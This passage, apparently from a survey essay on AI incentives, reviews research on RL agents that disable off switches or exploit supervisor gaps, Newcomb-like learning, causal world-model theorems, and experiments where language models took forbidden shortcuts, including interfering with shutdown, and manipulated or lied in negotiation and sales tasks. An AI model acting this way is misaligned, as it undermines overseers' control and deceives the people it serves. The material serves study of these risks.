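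Q-learning does so badly because it credits each reward to the act that actually took place. When the supervisor turns an exploit into an abort, the −3 lowers the score for aborting, while the score for exploiting stays at 3. Q-learning therefore behaves as if the supervisor did not exist. Empirical Sarsa scores its first choice by what happens next, so it learns to avoid the real task, but it ignores the supervisor once it is in the real task. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. They find the policy that behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in the real task.

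Langlois and Everitt explain these results by drawing a separate influence diagram for each algorithm. The diagram that a learner optimises can differ from the true causal structure of its environment. The diagram for Q-learning leaves out the supervisor, so it contains no incentive to get round the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning ignores every such modification if it stores a separate score for each act in each state and keeps trying every act in every state. Systems based on large neural networks do not store scores in this way, so the proof does not cover them.

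A learner that ignores overrides of its actions also ignores damage to itself. In another test, an agent could walk over a bottle of whisky, which earned a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning took the whisky, but in a separate test they did not disable their off switch. Agents trained with evolution strategies or empirical Sarsa avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get good behaviour in both tests by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the switch as a change to the agent's actions.

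### Learning to take both boxes

Evolution strategies compare whole policies, while Q-learning compares acts. This difference also matters when an environment responds directly to the agent's policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driverless car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using and treat it the same on both kinds of day, so comparing the days may favour careful driving. But if all such cars are always careful, other drivers will learn this and cut in front of them.

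Their version of Newcomb's problem works in the same way. Let q be the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. The predictor knows the policy and fills the opaque box with probability q. If the large prize is worth 10 and the small one 5, the expected rewards are:

- One box: 10q
- Both boxes: 10q + 5
- The policy as a whole: q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

The best policy is to take one box every time, which gives a reward of 10. But under any given policy, taking both boxes gives 5 more, so a value-based learner, which estimates the reward for each act as Q-learning does, moves towards taking both. As it does, the predictor fills the box less often, and the average reward falls to 5.

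Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the agent takes under it has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the acts with the highest estimates. A learner that stops experimenting too early can keep taking one box because it never learns that taking both would pay more.

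The result also depends on what the predictor foresees. If it predicts each act with 99% accuracy, including the random experiments, the learner's average rewards will match EDT's values for the two acts, and the learner will take one box. The same algorithm agrees with CDT when the predictor knows only the policy. Bell and colleagues think this case is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly, so that someone who reads its code knows the probabilities but not which act it will choose.

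In the Damascus problem, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes its highest-scoring act cannot do this, so its policy never converges. A learner that chooses more evenly between acts with similar scores did reach the right mixture in a variant of the problem, provided it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

Other research has studied learners that score whole policies, which usually learn to take one box. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalises the setting to environments that run copies of the agent to find out what it would do elsewhere. Oesterheld (2019) adds that if an overseer rewards an agent according to the utility the overseer expects from the agent's act, the agent's behaviour may reflect the overseer's decision theory as well as its own.

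Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, for later work. Developers often train language models with these methods, so we cannot use the theorem to predict what a language model would learn in Newcomb's problem.

### What a capable agent must have learned

A program that counts clicks may do well until conditions change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. They mean that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions alone.

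For example, suppose a program earns a reward of 1 for correctly predicting whether a patient will recover. We tell it that with probability q the patient has taken a drug, and that otherwise something has made recovery impossible. If the drug leads to recovery with probability r, the patient's chance of recovery is q × r. The program should therefore switch its prediction from "no" to "yes" when q × r passes 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.625, we can infer that r = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

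The proof uses many such mixtures of interventions to recover the graph and probabilities of everything that affects the utility. It works for almost all environments that meet its assumptions. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has errors proportional to the shortfall and may lack weak causal relations.

The agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it cannot observe, although it may know which intervention has taken place. Few real systems are likely to be this robust. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect anything that affects its utility. This rules out the recommender, whose posts change opinions and therefore clicks. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction, so its version of the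 theorem covers the kind of effect that an instrumental control incentive requires.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that stays in one environment but can pursue many goals, each consisting of up to n steps. Suppose its chance of reaching any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an act leads to some next state with probability P, the agent's policy reveals P to within

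√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. The theorem requires a finite, unchanging environment that the agent fully observes and in which it can reach any state from any other. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies what agents that see only their own history must store in memory to act competently.

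For an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, however, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy places no useful limits on the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. This gives some support to rewarding one step at a time, as in *MONA*, since a system trained this way does not need to learn how to influence people over many steps. But it may have learned this anyway, for instance from its pretraining text.

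These theorems concern what a capable agent knows, not what it pursues. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can use a causal model to pursue any objective in the same environment. An accurate model of users' opinions would therefore help a recommender whether it had learned to maximise clicks or to avoid changing those opinions.

### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that do not

Experiments on language models can test behaviour directly. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on seven office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using someone else's resources or interfering with a planned shutdown. Each model did every task three times under each of eight sets of conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Programs checked the final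 state of the files and services, so the main results did not depend on the models' explanations.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Each set of conditions had 210 runs, and the reported differences imply these counts:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with a vague policy instead of a ban | 14 |
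| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, useful, official procedure fails | 37 |

The comparison between the two permitted shortcuts is the most relevant to incentives, because the rules are the same for both but only one helps with the task. The experimenters looked for a change in behaviour, not in utility, so the comparison is closer to Carey's test for intention than to the test for an instrumental control incentive. The fall from 17 runs to 1 is evidence that the models took the shortcut because it helped, not just because they had permission or found it in the files.

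When the official procedure works, the diagram does not predict that a model will take a useful shortcut, because both routes complete the task and an optimal policy can use either. The official procedure failed in 210 runs. If completing the task were the only utility, an optimal policy would have taken the shortcut in all of them. The models took it in 37. Some may not have found the shortcut or managed to use it, but others reported the problem and left the task unfinished. Task completion is therefore a poor description of what these models learned to pursue, even though the failure of the official procedure had the largest effect in the study.

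Differences between models also suggest that training affects whether a model takes shortcuts. The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. Every model faced the same tasks, so the same diagram, with task completion as the utility, applies to all of them and cannot explain why only some took shortcuts.

The researchers also used AI models to review the records of all 86 cases. The reviewers found a deliberate step towards the task in 83 of them, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official procedure first. Only 11 of the 1,680 runs contained clear signs that a model suspected a test, though a model could suspect one without mentioning it. A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. When the official procedure failed, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18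 runs. They took it in 4 of 18 when the instructions included a reminder of the policy, and in 4 of 18 when they could complete the task by formally reporting the obstacle. A reminder does not change what the shortcut achieves, so its effect suggests that the models' behaviour depends on how they respond to instructions as well as on the gain.

### Incentives that are only words

In *Instrumental Choices*, telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, studied this question more widely, with six models, six tasks and 13,590 scenarios. They counted it as manipulation when a model distorted, withheld or arranged information in ways that undermined someone's ability to make an informed decision. They varied the instructions, from forbidding manipulation to allowing it, along with the incentive and the difficulty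 of succeeding without manipulation. The figures below show how strongly manipulation responded to each, averaged over the models and ignoring the direction of the change:

| Task | Instructions | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over tokens | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| Committee choosing a candidate | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 |
| Sorting a user's email | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
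| Contributing to a common fund | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Debate before jurors | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| Answering a buyer's questions | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.087 |

In the first two tasks, the incentive was part of the game. Two bargainers split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them, and paid a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for misstating their valuation. No lie could gain more than 100 tokens, so honesty was always better when the penalty was 250. At that penalty, five of the models almost stopped lying, but Llama 3.3 70B lied nearly as often as before. It may not have computed how the penalty changed its best choice, in which case it could not respond to the incentive.

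In the other four tasks, the prompt only restated a goal the model already had or gave that goal more weight. Zaman and colleagues conclude that such incentives have no effect unless developers also change the reward or the task. The influence diagram explains some of these results more simply. Multiplying every utility by ten leaves the same policies optimal, so a system that follows its incentives should not change its behaviour.

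The averages also hide differences between models. In the email task, the prompt suggested that messages on a certain topic would count against the model's performance. The average response to this incentive was 0.079, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.203, Grok 4 scored 0.187, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.000. The wording of the prompt alone therefore seems to have affected some models. The researchers warn that the sizes of these figures cannot be compared directly across tasks, which weakens their contrast between incentives in the game and incentives in the prompt.

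What they call difficulty is often closer to what the diagram represents as an incentive, because it determines how much manipulation helps. The models misled buyers more often when the product was defective and an honest answer would lose the sale. But a defective product also gives a seller more to hide, so the experiment does not fully separate the gain from misleading buyers from the opportunity to do so.

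A model's tendency to manipulate in one task barely predicted its tendency in another. The average correlation between the models' rankings on the first five tasks was only 0.055. This makes it hard to attribute the results to a general disposition to manipulate, though training may have given each model different habits for different situations.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, also found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often models succeeded, in 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks (p = 0.62). A policy that allocated more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%. But extra resources make a system more capable, so this improvement is not evidence that it responded to a reward.

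### Newcomb-like questions

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on cases such as a game against a copy of oneself. Some questions, such as what a given theory recommends, had answers that all decision theorists accept. Others were about what to do when the theories disagree. The models differed considerably in the theory they favoured, but each was fairly consistent across kinds of question. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour EDT.

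The value-based learners that ended up taking both boxes played the game repeatedly and received the reward, whereas the language models only answered questions about it and gained nothing from either answer, so the two findings need not conflict. The language models' answers are evidence of a disposition acquired in training, perhaps from text in which people discuss these problems. The dataset does not test whether a model would follow an incentive to influence a predictor or a copy.

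The answers still matter for proposals to have copies of a model check each other's work, since a model that favours EDT may cooperate with its copy. But a model may not act on the theory it favours in its answers, so a developer would need to test the copies together.
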